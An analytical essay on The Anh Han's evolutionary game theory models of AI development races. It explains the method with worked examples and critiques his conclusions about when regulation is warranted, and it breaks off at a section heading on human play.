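# The Anh Han's case for evolutionary game theory as a tool for AI governance

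## Who The Anh Han is and how an evolutionary game model works

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population when players copy the strategies of those who earn more. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain conflict between animals, and economists and computer scientists have since used it to study cooperation among people, firms and states. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in north-east England, applies it to companies and countries competing to develop artificial intelligence. He argues that regulators can use such models to learn when AI development needs rules and which rules would work.

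### Han and his papers

Han has worked at Teesside University since 2014, and it lists him as Professor in Computer Science and lead of its Center for Digital Innovation. His doctorate, from the Universidade Nova de Lisboa in 2012, examined how reading another player's intentions and making commitments might help selfish players cooperate. In his commitment models, players can pay to arrange a deal before they play, and anyone who accepts the deal and then breaks it owes compensation. Cooperation spreads if the cost of arranging the deal is small enough compared with the benefit of cooperation. Han moved into AI with a grant in July 2018, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded him $224,747 for a project on incentives for safety agreements in an AI race. The grant was one of ten from a $2 million donation by Elon Musk, according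 to *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018). Han said he hoped to produce "model-based advice" for policy makers. Teesside University's record lists the project as running from November 2018 to July 2021, with partner universities in Lisbon and Brussels. Two of his regular co-authors work in those cities: Luís Moniz Pereira, who supervised his doctorate, and Tom Lenaerts.

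Alongside the technical papers, Han has written five pieces that state his position or survey his work:

- January 2019: Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, set out a research agenda. They planned to build basic models of an AI race and then to test how rewards and punishments change the racers' behaviour.
- March 2021: the same three authors addressed general readers in The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, where they distinguished short "AI sprints" from long "AI marathons".
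- 2022: Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, surveyed his group's research for the journal AI Communications. AI governance is one of four strands in it.
- November 2023: Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, gave mathematicians a short brief on the method, with a page of lessons for AI policy. It appears to be the English version of a Vietnamese article from 2022 that he lists among his *Publications*.
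- March 2026: Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, proposed six research directions for societies in which people and AI systems interact. The sixth is how AI development and its regulation shape each other.

The technical paper *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race model on which most of Han's policy advice rests. Its methods section gives the fullest account of the method, which the shorter pieces only sketch. Following the method requires no prior knowledge of game theory, and a made-up example with small numbers is enough to show how each part works.

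### Payoffs depend on what everyone else does

Suppose the firms in an industry deal with one another in pairs. Each firm either builds its product to a shared standard or keeps its own format. If both firms in a pair use the standard, they gain a lot because their products work together. If only one adopts it, that firm has spent its money for nothing. A firm that keeps its own format earns the same modest amount whatever its partner does.

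| A firm's payoff | Partner uses the standard | Partner uses its own format |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the standard | 5 | 0 |
| Firm uses its own format | 3 | 3 |

If every firm deals with every other, a firm's success is its average earnings across all its partners. When 80 per cent of the others use the standard, adopting it brings in 4 on average, while keeping the firm's own format brings in 3. When only 40 per cent use it, adopting it brings in 2. The two choices earn the same when 60 per cent use it. Which strategy does better therefore depends on how many firms use each. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Han counts it among the defining properties of the approach.

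Evolutionary game theorists also call the average payoff "fitness", a term from biology, where it refers to an animal's number of offspring. Han and colleagues interpret a firm's fitness as social success, meaning that the more a player earns, the more likely others are to imitate it.

Classical game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, instead works out what rational players would choose if each of them knew the payoffs and expected the others to reason just as well. Applied to the same table, it gives two stable outcomes in which all firms do the same thing. Either they all use the standard or each uses its own format, and no firm gains by switching alone. Rationality by itself does not determine which of the two an industry will end up in.

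In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to study contests between animals without assuming that the animals reason about their choices. In their approach, successful behaviour becomes more common and unsuccessful behaviour dies out. The firms in Han's models reason more than these animals but less than fully rational players. They notice who is doing well and tend to follow, but they do not work out the best reply to everyone else's plans.

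### One act of copying

The rule of change in these models is social learning, which means that a player tends to copy another player who is doing better. At each step one player, A, compares its average payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another player, B, picked at random. A then takes over B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The selection intensity, β, sets how strongly a difference in payoff affects the chance of copying. If β = 0.1 and B's payoff is 10 higher than A's, the exponent is −1 and A copies B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If B's payoff is 10 lower, A still copies B with probability of about 0.27, so players in these models regularly make mistakes. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and the probability is always 0.5. At β = 1, a lead of 10 makes copying almost certain.

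Only the product of β and the payoff gap enters the formula, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β therefore means little without knowing the scale of the payoffs. Han and colleagues used β = 0.01 for the graphs in the 2019 agenda and mostly 0.1 in the race-model paper. Both values are modelling choices, not estimates from observing how AI companies imitate each other. As general guidance, Han notes that weak selection is abundant in nature, while researchers have reported that strong selection predominates in social settings.

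### Can one newcomer take over?

Copying alone cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so the models add rare random changes in which a player switches strategy regardless of payoffs. Han and colleagues assume that these changes are so rare that each new strategy either takes over the whole population or disappears before the next one arises. At most two strategies are then present at any time. They assume this to simplify the computation, and they state that it does not affect their analytical results.

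The next thing to work out is the chance that one newcomer's strategy takes over. Call the size of the population Z, and let j be the number of players who currently use the new strategy. Each act of copying can raise j by one, lower it by one or leave it alone. With T⁺(j) for the chance of a rise and T⁻(j) for the chance of a fall, the takeover probability is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i=1}^{Z−1} Π_{j=1}^{i} T⁻(j)/T⁺(j))

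Under the copying rule above, each ratio T⁻/T⁺ reduces to e^(−β × the newcomers' payoff lead when there are j of them). The ratio is below one when the newcomers are ahead, which makes a takeover more likely, and above one when they are behind, which makes it less likely. If β = 0, every ratio equals one, the sum comes to Z − 1, and the takeover probability is 1/Z. In a population of 100, a newcomer with no advantage therefore takes over by luck one time in a hundred. This probability is a useful baseline for judging any other strategy.

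Most of the calculations in the race-model paper use Z = 100 and β = 0.1, and this example uses the same values. If every firm uses its own format and one tries the standard, that firm earns nothing while the others earn 3. About 60 firms have to join it before the standard earns more, and its chance of taking over is roughly one in 300,000. If every firm uses the standard and one goes back to its own format, that firm is also at a disadvantage, but a smaller one. Only about 40 others have to follow it before using their own formats earns more, and the chance of a complete switch back is roughly one in 1,700. Both figures are far below one in a hundred, so each convention is hard to displace, but the shared standard is much easier to displace than the separate formats.

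### The long run, and a shortcut to it

Because newcomers are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in a uniform state, with every player doing the same thing. It occasionally jumps from one uniform state to another, and the takeover probabilities determine how often. These jumps form a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of the next jump depends only on the present state. Researchers can use those chances to calculate the long-run distribution, the share of time the population spends in each state.

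In the example, the industry spends about 99.5 per cent of its time with every firm on its own format and about 0.5 per cent with every firm on the standard, even though every firm would earn 5 on the standard and only 3 without it. With β = 0.01 the split is about 63 to 37, and with β = 0 it is even.

A simple inequality gives the direction of the split without any of this computation. Let A and B now stand for strategies instead of players, and write π_AB for what strategy A earns against strategy B. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if

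π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB

The inequality holds when A earns more on average than B against an even mix of the two. An A newcomer is then more likely to take over a population of B players than a B newcomer is to take over a population of A players. The standard scores 5 + 0 = 5 and the own format scores 3 + 3 = 6, so the own format wins. According to Han and colleagues, in large populations the condition holds for any intensity of selection, β. This makes the results more trustworthy, because β is the number the modeller knows least about. A wrong guess at β changes the size of the split between two strategies but not which one comes out ahead.

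The inequality also shows when imitation leads a population to a worse outcome. If two firms on the standard earned 7 each instead of 5, the standard would be risk-dominant and the industry would mostly settle on it without intervention. If they earned less than 3, the firms would be better off without it. Between 3 and 6, all the firms would be better off on the standard, but imitation leads them away from it. The race model contains a region with the same structure, with safety precautions in place of the standard, and Han's case for regulation starts from that region.

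The same scheme works for models with three strategies, such as the race model, whose Markov chain has three states. The formulas above assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone interacts with everyone else and can copy anyone. When Han puts players on a network, where each meets only its neighbours, exact formulas are hard to derive and he relies more on computer simulation.

### What the model can tell a regulator

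Such a calculation shows which behaviour prevails under which conditions. In the 2023 brief, Han considers 100 development teams that start with randomly chosen strategies. He varies how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions and how likely a disaster then becomes, and for each combination he calculates how common unsafe behaviour is in the long run. A reader who has estimates of the speed gain and the risk for a particular technology can look up which behaviour prevails. Those estimates have to come from outside the model, which covers only the strategies the modeller has included.

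The model does not supply dates either. Each step is one opportunity to copy somebody, which could be a week or a year, and Han says he makes no assumption about how long it takes to reach supremacy in a given field of AI. In an article for general readers in The Conversation, he and his co-authors make a bolder claim, describing how they change the variables "to predict how real-world AI races might pan out". The method supports only conditional predictions, that if the payoffs and risks have certain values, imitation pushes developers in a certain direction.

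A long-run share can be correct and still be a poor guide to the near future. In the example, an industry that started on the shared standard would eventually leave it, but on average only after about 1,700 separate firms had tried to break away, so the long-run share of 0.5 per cent would be a poor forecast of that industry's next ten years. How much this matters depends on the payoffs. A newcomer with a large advantage can take over at the first or second attempt, and the long-run distribution is then useful for predicting the near future too. When takeovers are hard, the starting point may matter more than anything in the payoff table.

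## Han's argument that AI policy needs population models

Han's method yields only conditional predictions, so regulators need a reason to rely on it, and he has defended it in position papers since 2019. He argues that data on AI races are scarce, so policy has to rely on models, and that these models must let behaviour change because developers react to one another. He also argues that regulators can do harm by intervening too much as well as too little, so they should test rules in a model first. Finally, he holds that AI races differ enough from climate change and nuclear rivalry to need their own models. The objections below follow from his own papers and from other models of the same problem, and none comes from a published critic of Han.

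### Scarce data

In a 1980 book on the social control of technology, David Collingridge described a dilemma for regulators. Nobody can predict a technology's effects well while it is new, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widespread that it is hard to change. Han and colleagues cite this dilemma at the start of the race-model paper and conclude that researchers have to model the AI race because they cannot yet observe enough of it. In the 2026 paper on social physics, Han and colleagues still found few attempts to quantify what proposed AI rules would do.

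The same shortage limits the model, however, because someone has to estimate the disaster risk and the speed gained by skipping precautions. Han and colleagues argue that a regulator need not know exactly when a race will end, only whether it is early or late, because that determines which kind of rule could help. But even this is hard to know, and their paper notes that experts' forecasts differ widely between fields and regions. The regulator also needs a rough value for the final prize, because a race counts as early if that prize, divided by the number of development steps, far exceeds the income from one step. In an early race, the paper says, it is "essential to know" the risk and the speed.

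Han conceded in 2023 that this problem remains even when the time-scale is known. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues had already cited it as a reason to prefer voluntary commitments in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), because regulators would need the missing numbers before they could penalise only harmful risk-taking. Scarce data are a good reason to use a model to find out which quantities matter, but not to trust its results for any particular technology.

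### Developers who adapt to one another

Before Han's work on AI races, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

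Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. Gain and loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions. Knowledge makes things worse in this example: if each of the two teams learns its own capability, or both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because weak teams gamble and leaders with a close rival cut corners.

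Han and colleagues objected in the 2019 agenda that this model leaves out how teams change their strategies over time and does not examine rewards or penalties. The objection about rewards and penalties is fair. But Armstrong and colleagues had already noted that teams could reach equilibrium gradually, through a ratchet in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. If a game has only one equilibrium, modelling the steps towards it may add little.

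How players adapt matters more when a game has several stable outcomes. Han's race model has one stable outcome at some levels of disaster risk and two at others. In an early race where skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the paper's payoffs make skipping them the better choice whatever the rival does, up to a disaster risk of about two thirds. Rational players and imitators therefore both end up unsafe. Above two thirds, all-safe and all-unsafe are both stable. Classical theory does not determine which of the two players will reach, but a model of imitation does, and it favours safety once the risk passes about 78 per cent.

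It is less clear that AI companies imitate at all. A few laboratories that plan years ahead may anticipate each other's moves instead of copying whoever is doing better. The race-model paper's main results also use 100 developers who copy one another, and there may be far fewer laboratories than that. Han and colleagues expected in 2019 that a race might come down to a few teams, or two. The paper extends the analysis to more than two competitors per race, but that is different from changing the number of developers who copy one another.

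That number affects the answer. The simple inequality for risk dominance holds in large populations. For a population of Z players, the copying rule gives the exact condition

(Z − 2)π_AA + Zπ_AB > Zπ_BA + (Z − 2)π_BB

At Z = 100 this hardly differs from the simple version. At Z = 2 only the payoffs from mixed pairs remain, so the strategy that earns more against the other prevails, and in an early race that is nearly always the unsafe one. In the example above, the risk at which safety prevails rises from about 78 per cent with 100 imitators to about 85 per cent with five. Han's standard setting would therefore understate how strongly the race favours unsafe development if a handful of laboratories imitated each other, but it might overstate this if they planned ahead and negotiated.

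*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which Han co-wrote, defends models of noisy imitation on the ground that they explain how people behave in controlled experiments. But experimental volunteers differ greatly from company boards. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, which uses evolutionary game theory to study whether people check AI output, Hila (2026) faults the field's early models for fixing each player's type and pairing players at random, when real people learn, talk and choose whom to deal with. Han's players do learn, but in the basic race model they still meet at random. Han reported in 2022 that when some developers have many more connections than others, private and collective interests conflict less and the need for regulation shrinks. Making the model more realistic can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for regulation.

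### Too much regulation and too little

Han considers both excessive regulation and neglect dangerous. He and his colleagues warned in 2019 that exaggerated fears lead to rules that obstruct useful AI, while complacency leads developers to skip precautions. In The Conversation, he and his co-authors gave better cancer diagnosis and climate modelling as examples of benefits that heavy-handed rules might prevent. Han added in 2022 that a highly regulated field is harder for start-ups to enter, which can leave the market to a few big companies. He concluded that regulators first need to understand how developers compete and how each policy would change that competition.

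The 2019 agenda listed measures that a model could compare. Developers can punish an unsafe rival by refusing to share knowledge with it or by damaging its reputation. A public body can grant or withhold access to shared data and tools. Earlier research on cooperation had shown that the order of such measures matters. Under "first carrot, then stick", an institution rewards cooperators until they are common enough and then switches to punishing the rest, which establishes full cooperation more efficiently than either measure alone. In models of climate cooperation, local institutions also did better than a single global one. Han's most practical reason for modelling is that a government could hardly try one scheme after another on a real industry.

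Whether a rule counts as excessive depends on whose losses the model includes. The race model defines social welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the early race with a speed gain of 1.5, developers as a group do better with precautions once the disaster risk exceeds one third. If a disaster also caused the public a loss equal to the prize, and the model counted that loss, the threshold would fall to one sixth. If the public's loss were ten times the prize, the threshold would be about 3 per cent. Counting the public's gains from faster innovation, which the model also leaves out, would raise the threshold.

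Han and colleagues examined setbacks that spread from one racer to the others, and their conclusions for early races stayed the same, but they still did not count harm to people outside the race. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) argue in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* that failing to cooperate when it matters does more harm than cooperating when it was unnecessary, so overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. Han's worry about over-regulation is reasonable for a product whose failure mainly hurts its maker, but much less persuasive when the possible victims are other people.

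### How AI differs from climate change and nuclear arms

Researchers had already built evolutionary models of climate agreements, so Han has to explain why AI needs different ones. In a climate model, each country is reluctant to pay for a target that benefits everyone, and all the countries suffer if they miss it. Han and colleagues argued in 2019 that the winner of an AI race gains a large advantage over the others, and that the risk falls more on the developer who took it. An AI race also differs from nuclear rivalry, because an unsafe AI system endangers its creator, while a country's own arsenal is not usually a direct threat to it. Han and colleagues repeated both contrasts in 2026 and added that the most severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users.

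The claim about who bears the risk is the weakest part of the argument. The 2019 agenda at one point describes a disaster in which all teams lose the race, and it warns that accidents could destroy public trust in AI generally, which would hurt careful developers too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

LaCroix and Mohseni went further and modelled AI ethics with the same structure as a climate game. They divided a population of 100 into groups of up to 20, which might stand for laboratories or university departments. Each member either gives up a share of its endowment to follow an ethical norm or ignores the norm. If too few members of a group follow it, then with some probability everyone in the group loses part of their endowment. The members learn by the same copying rule as Han's players. Norms spread more easily when following them requires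 only a small contribution, when people think failure is likely and would cause large losses, and above all when groups are small. A member's choice decides the outcome in a group of one but makes almost no difference in a very large group, where members who ignore the norm still keep their contribution.

Based on these results, LaCroix and Mohseni advised keeping agreements small, voluntary and limited to a few demands. UNESCO was then preparing a global recommendation on AI ethics, and they saw little reason to expect more from it than from the 84 existing sets of principles. Like Han, they doubted that conclusions about climate would carry over directly to AI. They were also more cautious about their own results, calling them "tentative hypotheses" that need evidence and experiments.

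In all three models, safety is harder to achieve with more participants. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams raise the danger. In Han's, more competitors per race widen the range of conditions that warrant regulation, and in LaCroix and Mohseni's, larger groups cooperate less. Because the models use different payoffs, this shared result deserves more confidence than one that depends on Han's assumption about who bears the risk.

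### Language models as stand-in players

Buscemi and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test this kind of model with something other than simulated imitators. They had large language models play a governance game that differs from the race model. In it, a user decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them.

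If the user trusts the product, the developer and the regulator each receive 4. Compliance costs the developer 0.5, and an enforcing regulator takes 1.5 from a developer who breaks the rules. Enforcement costs the regulator either 0.5 or 5. Punishing an offender costs it a further 0.5 but earns it a bonus, whose size the researchers varied. The user gains 4 from safe AI, and either gains 0.8 or loses 0.4 from unsafe AI. In one version users either trust or do not, while in the other they can choose to adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcement.

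The researchers put these payoffs into written instructions and had the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play all three roles. The players could not communicate. They played both single games and ten-round series. The table compares the most common behaviour in three of the single-game settings with what evolutionary game theory predicts.

| Setting | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
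|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, costly enforcement | Users trust; developers and regulators usually break or neglect the rules | Users mostly do not trust | Users trust; the others comply and enforce |
| Conditional trust, cheap enforcement | Users trust; the others comply and enforce | As predicted | No trust, compliance or enforcement |
| Conditional trust, costly enforcement | No trust, compliance or enforcement | Mostly trust and compliance | As predicted |

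Each language model matched the theory in a different one of these settings. Making trust conditional encouraged good behaviour with GPT-4o but destroyed it with Mistral Large. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and then became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players fell and then recovered. When the researchers gave one player at a time a personality, such as making the user cautious or the regulator lenient, both models mostly settled on no trust, no compliance and no enforcement.

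Closer agreement would not have shown much about companies either. A language model that picks the better number from a payoff table has shown that it can follow instructions. Unlike a company, it has no shareholders, and its training data includes a great deal of commentary on AI regulation. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's lack of trust may reflect its training data. The players also do not copy more successful peers, so the experiment cannot support the social learning mechanism on which Han's predictions depend. Both language models are now well behind current ones, which might play differently from both. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a language model to choosing a sample of human subjects, and they present their explanations as hypotheses, but their statement that the results offer guidance for AI regulation goes beyond the evidence.

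### Gaps that Han and his co-authors acknowledge

In the 2026 paper, Han and colleagues name two gaps in existing models of AI development, including Han's own. The models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although open and proprietary AI systems may coexist and serve different markets. They also give little attention to how companies may cooperate, for instance by testing each other's systems for dangers or agreeing in advance to share extraordinary profits. If second place is worth a good deal, companies have less incentive to cut corners, and that incentive drives the race model's early results.

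The models also leave out the society around the developers. Users who distrust a product can refuse it, and a public scandal can change what safety is worth to a company. The three-player game includes users, but only as a single average user. Hila's work suggests that users can also create a collective problem, because each may save effort by not checking an AI system's output, and together they lower the standard of what everyone relies on.

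For mixed populations of people and AI systems, the 2026 paper calls for models calibrated with experiments and field data. For AI development and regulation, it proposes scenario analysis, experiments and more simulations with language models, but does not mention field data. Yet the race model needs data from real companies at least as much as the mixed-population models need field data.

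## What the AI race model says about when to regulate

Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Francisco Santos published the race-model paper in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2020. They conclude that a race needs regulation only within a certain range of disaster risk. Outside that range, rules either change nothing or make the developers worse off. The range depends mainly on how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions and on how soon the race will end.

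### The rules of the race

Two developers compete for supremacy in some field of AI, which they reach by completing W development steps. The first to finish wins a prize B, and they split it if they finish together. In every round, each developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE means following precautions, which costs c and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE means skipping them, which costs nothing and moves the developer forward s steps, where s is greater than 1, so a developer who always chooses UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds. The developers also share a market income b in each round, in proportion to their speeds.

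Playing UNSAFE carries two risks. In each round there is a chance p_fo that somebody finds out, and then customers reject the product and the developer earns nothing for that round. A developer who always plays UNSAFE also has a chance p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained, including the prize. A developer who plays UNSAFE half the time has half that chance of disaster.

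Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer plays SAFE in the first round, then copies its rival's previous move. Han and colleagues included this strategy because companies may drop precautions when they see a rival gaining from doing so. Social learning spreads whichever strategy earns the most per round.

In most of their calculations, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the income of 4, so the race counts as early. If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the race counts as late.

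### Two thresholds in an early race

In an early race, the income, the cost of precautions and the income lost by being found out are all too small to matter next to the prize, which is worth B/W per step. In units of B/W, two safe developers tie and earn 1/2 each per round. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so they earn (1 − p_r)s/2 each. An unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and earns (1 − p_r)s, while the safe one gets nothing.

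Safety is collectively better when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones:

1/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2, which gives p_r > 1 − 1/s

For safety to prevail under imitation, it has to be risk-dominant over skipping precautions:

1/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, which gives p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The conditional strategy has the same threshold because it reacts only in the second round, when the unsafe rival is already ahead and will win the prize.

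With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which divide the levels of risk into three zones. The table gives the payoffs, in units of B/W, at one level of risk in each zone.

| Disaster risk | Both safe (each) | Both unsafe (each) | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Innovation |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | Compliance |

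At a risk of 0.6, both developers would be better off if both took precautions. But a developer who skips them while its rival is careful earns 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the rival earns nothing. Imitation therefore leads the whole population to skip precautions, and everyone earns 0.3. In an early race, Han and colleagues consider regulation essential only in this dilemma zone. At 0.9, in the compliance zone, skipping precautions earns so little that safety prevails without a rule. At 0.2, in the innovation zone, developers who all take the risk earn 0.6, and a rule that forced them to be careful would cut that to 0.5. Han repeated in 2022 that neither of these two zones requires regulation.

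That view is too optimistic about the compliance zone. Even at a risk of 0.9, a lone careful developer among unsafe rivals earns nothing, while the others earn 0.075. Taking precautions earns more than skipping them only once about 18 per cent of developers take them, so an industry that starts out unsafe could stay that way for a long time. Han and colleagues do acknowledge that regulators might help there by speeding up the adoption of safe behaviour.

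Neither threshold contains p_fo, so inspections that only take away an offender's current income have no effect in an early race. Han and colleagues found that this remains true even if the offender also loses its income in all later rounds, and concluded that regulators should control the speed of development instead. But the dilemma zone is 2/(3s) wide, so it widens as the speed gain s shrinks. Cutting s from 1.5 to 1.1 moves the zone from 0.33–0.78 to 0.09–0.70. This would help at a risk of 0.75, but at 0.6 developers would still be in the zone, and at 0.2 they would enter it. Because the winner takes everything, even a slight lead is worth cheating for, so a speed limit solves the problem at every level of risk only if it removes the advantage completely.

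### Whether the innovation zone survives outside harm

The innovation zone matters most for Han's warnings about over-regulation, and it depends on counting only what developers gain and lose. At a risk of 0.2, taking risks raises each developer's payoff by 0.1 B/W. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, the expected outside harm would be 0.2 times its size, so an outside harm above 0.5 B/W per developer would make safety the better outcome. This threshold is calculated from Han and colleagues' payoffs and is not one of their results. Over a whole race between two unsafe developers, this threshold comes to a third of the prize for each developer. A serious accident with a widely used AI system could easily do the public that much harm, although the benefit of getting a useful system earlier would have to be weighed against it.

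Han and colleagues tested disasters that spread between racers and found that the early-race thresholds did not change, but this result does not answer this objection. In that extended model, a safe developer loses part of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. A safe developer who faces an unsafe one has already lost the prize, though, and can lose only the small income that the early-race formulas ignore, so the thresholds could hardly have moved. Members of the public, however, can lose their savings or their health, which do not depend on who wins the race.

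The extended model also keeps the risk for a pair of unsafe developers at p_r, as if they faced a single disaster between them. Suppose instead that each could cause a separate disaster that ruined both. At a risk of 0.2, they would keep their winnings with probability 0.8 × 0.8. Each would then earn 0.48, less than the 0.5 it would earn with precautions, so taking the risk would be the worse choice for the developers themselves, even without counting the effect on the public.

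Han and colleagues also make a less obvious assumption by comparing average payoffs per round, which makes speed valuable to the developers as a group. Over a whole race at a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers expect 0.4 B each and two safe ones get 0.5 B. The unsafe pair come out ahead only because they finish in two thirds of the time. Comparing payoffs per round makes sense if another race of the same kind starts straight away, as it might for successive versions of a product, but less sense for a prize that a developer can win only once, which is how Han and colleagues describe supremacy in a field. If developers cared about the total payoff, not how quickly they received it, safety would be collectively better at any risk above zero but would prevail only at risks above two thirds. The innovation zone would disappear, and the dilemma zone would cover every risk below two thirds.

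### Late races and the case for encouraging risk

When the prize is too distant to matter, developers compete for the income in each round. Two safe developers earn b/2 − c each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2 each. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of being found out (p_fo = 0), safe developers earn 1 and unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r), so safety is collectively better when the risk p_r exceeds 0.5. Speed no longer affects this comparison, because two equally fast developers split the income evenly at any speed.

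Han and colleagues found that developers in a late race can be too careful. They calculated that the conditional strategy prevails over the always-unsafe one once the risk exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers therefore take precautions even though they would earn more without them. Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking in such cases and add that less monitoring can raise social welfare.

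The figure of 0.25 comes from a doubtful entry in the payoff matrix of the January 2020 preprint. Against an always-unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer plays SAFE once and UNSAFE in every later round. According to the paper's own description, its disaster risk should then be almost the full p_r. The matrix reduces the always-unsafe developer's payoff by that risk but leaves the conditional developer's payoff whole. Without the risk, the conditional strategy prevails when

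1 + 2 > 2(1 − p_r) + 2(1 − p_r), which gives p_r > 0.25

With the risk, the condition is

1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 2(1 − p_r) + 2(1 − p_r), which gives p_r > 0.5

Safety also becomes collectively better at exactly 0.5, so there is no longer a range in which the conditional strategy makes developers too careful. The preprint ties the risk of disaster to each participant's own unsafe moves, so the original entry can't be defended by assuming that only the winner of a race can suffer one. When Han and colleagues let a disaster hit both racers equally, they too found the higher threshold and reported that the late race's dilemma zone vanished.

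The comparison between always-safe and always-unsafe developers is unaffected, because an always-safe developer never takes the risk. Without detection, the always-safe strategy prevails only when the risk is above 0.64, so developers are not cautious enough. If the probability of detection, p_fo, is 0.5, always-safe developers prevail at every level of risk, even though developers would jointly earn more without precautions at risks up to one third. By the same calculation, developers become too cautious once p_fo exceeds about 0.18.

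Part of the case for encouraging risk therefore still holds after the correction, but only where monitoring is already fairly effective. Even there, it depends on a narrow definition of welfare, which counts the income a developer loses when customers reject an unsafe product but not any harm those customers avoid. It would be premature to recommend less monitoring on that basis.

### More competitors and uneven networks

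With more than two developers in an early race, one of them skipping precautions is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones. Han and colleagues showed that with N developers safety prevails only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

At s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.78 for two developers, 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five. The level at which safety becomes collectively better stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone shrinks.

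Extra competitors also enlarge the dilemma zone in a late race, but there they strengthen the paper's case for risk-taking. They share a fixed income b, while each pays the full cost c of its own precautions. With b = 4 and c = 1, four careful developers would earn nothing. That result depends on the market staying the same size however many companies enter it, which is a poor assumption for a growing industry.

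Language models playing the race did not follow the formula. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, which Han co-wrote, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models and found that unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players grew from three to five. The pattern varied by model. Language models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, so their play is weak evidence for or against the formula.

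The model's results also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues placed populations of between 100 and 1,024 simulated developers on networks, where each raced against its neighbours and could copy only them. Each developer followed one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, the results hardly differed from those of a well-mixed population, and increasing the number to eight changed little. On scale-free networks, where developers had four links on average but a few hubs had very many, safe behaviour survived over a much broader range of risk in early races, and the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear.

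A likely reason is that neighbours copy hubs. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe hub does well until its neighbours imitate it, after which it earns only 0.3 per link, whereas a safe hub whose neighbours imitate it earns 0.5. Because a hub earns from many races, this difference adds up, and safe hubs outcompete unsafe ones.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected developers, or hubs, always act safely. Converting a small minority of hubs made early races much safer in the dilemma zone, but in the innovation zone most other developers kept taking risks. In late races, converting the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where the developers would have earned more by taking risks. They therefore suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies.

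The suggestion is attractive because a handful of companies lead AI development, but the result is fragile. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved almost like a well-mixed population. The benefit therefore depends on companies copying whoever has the largest total profit rather than whoever does best per market. In late races, uneven networks also sometimes allowed unsafe behaviour to spread even though safety was collectively better.

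### How people play the race

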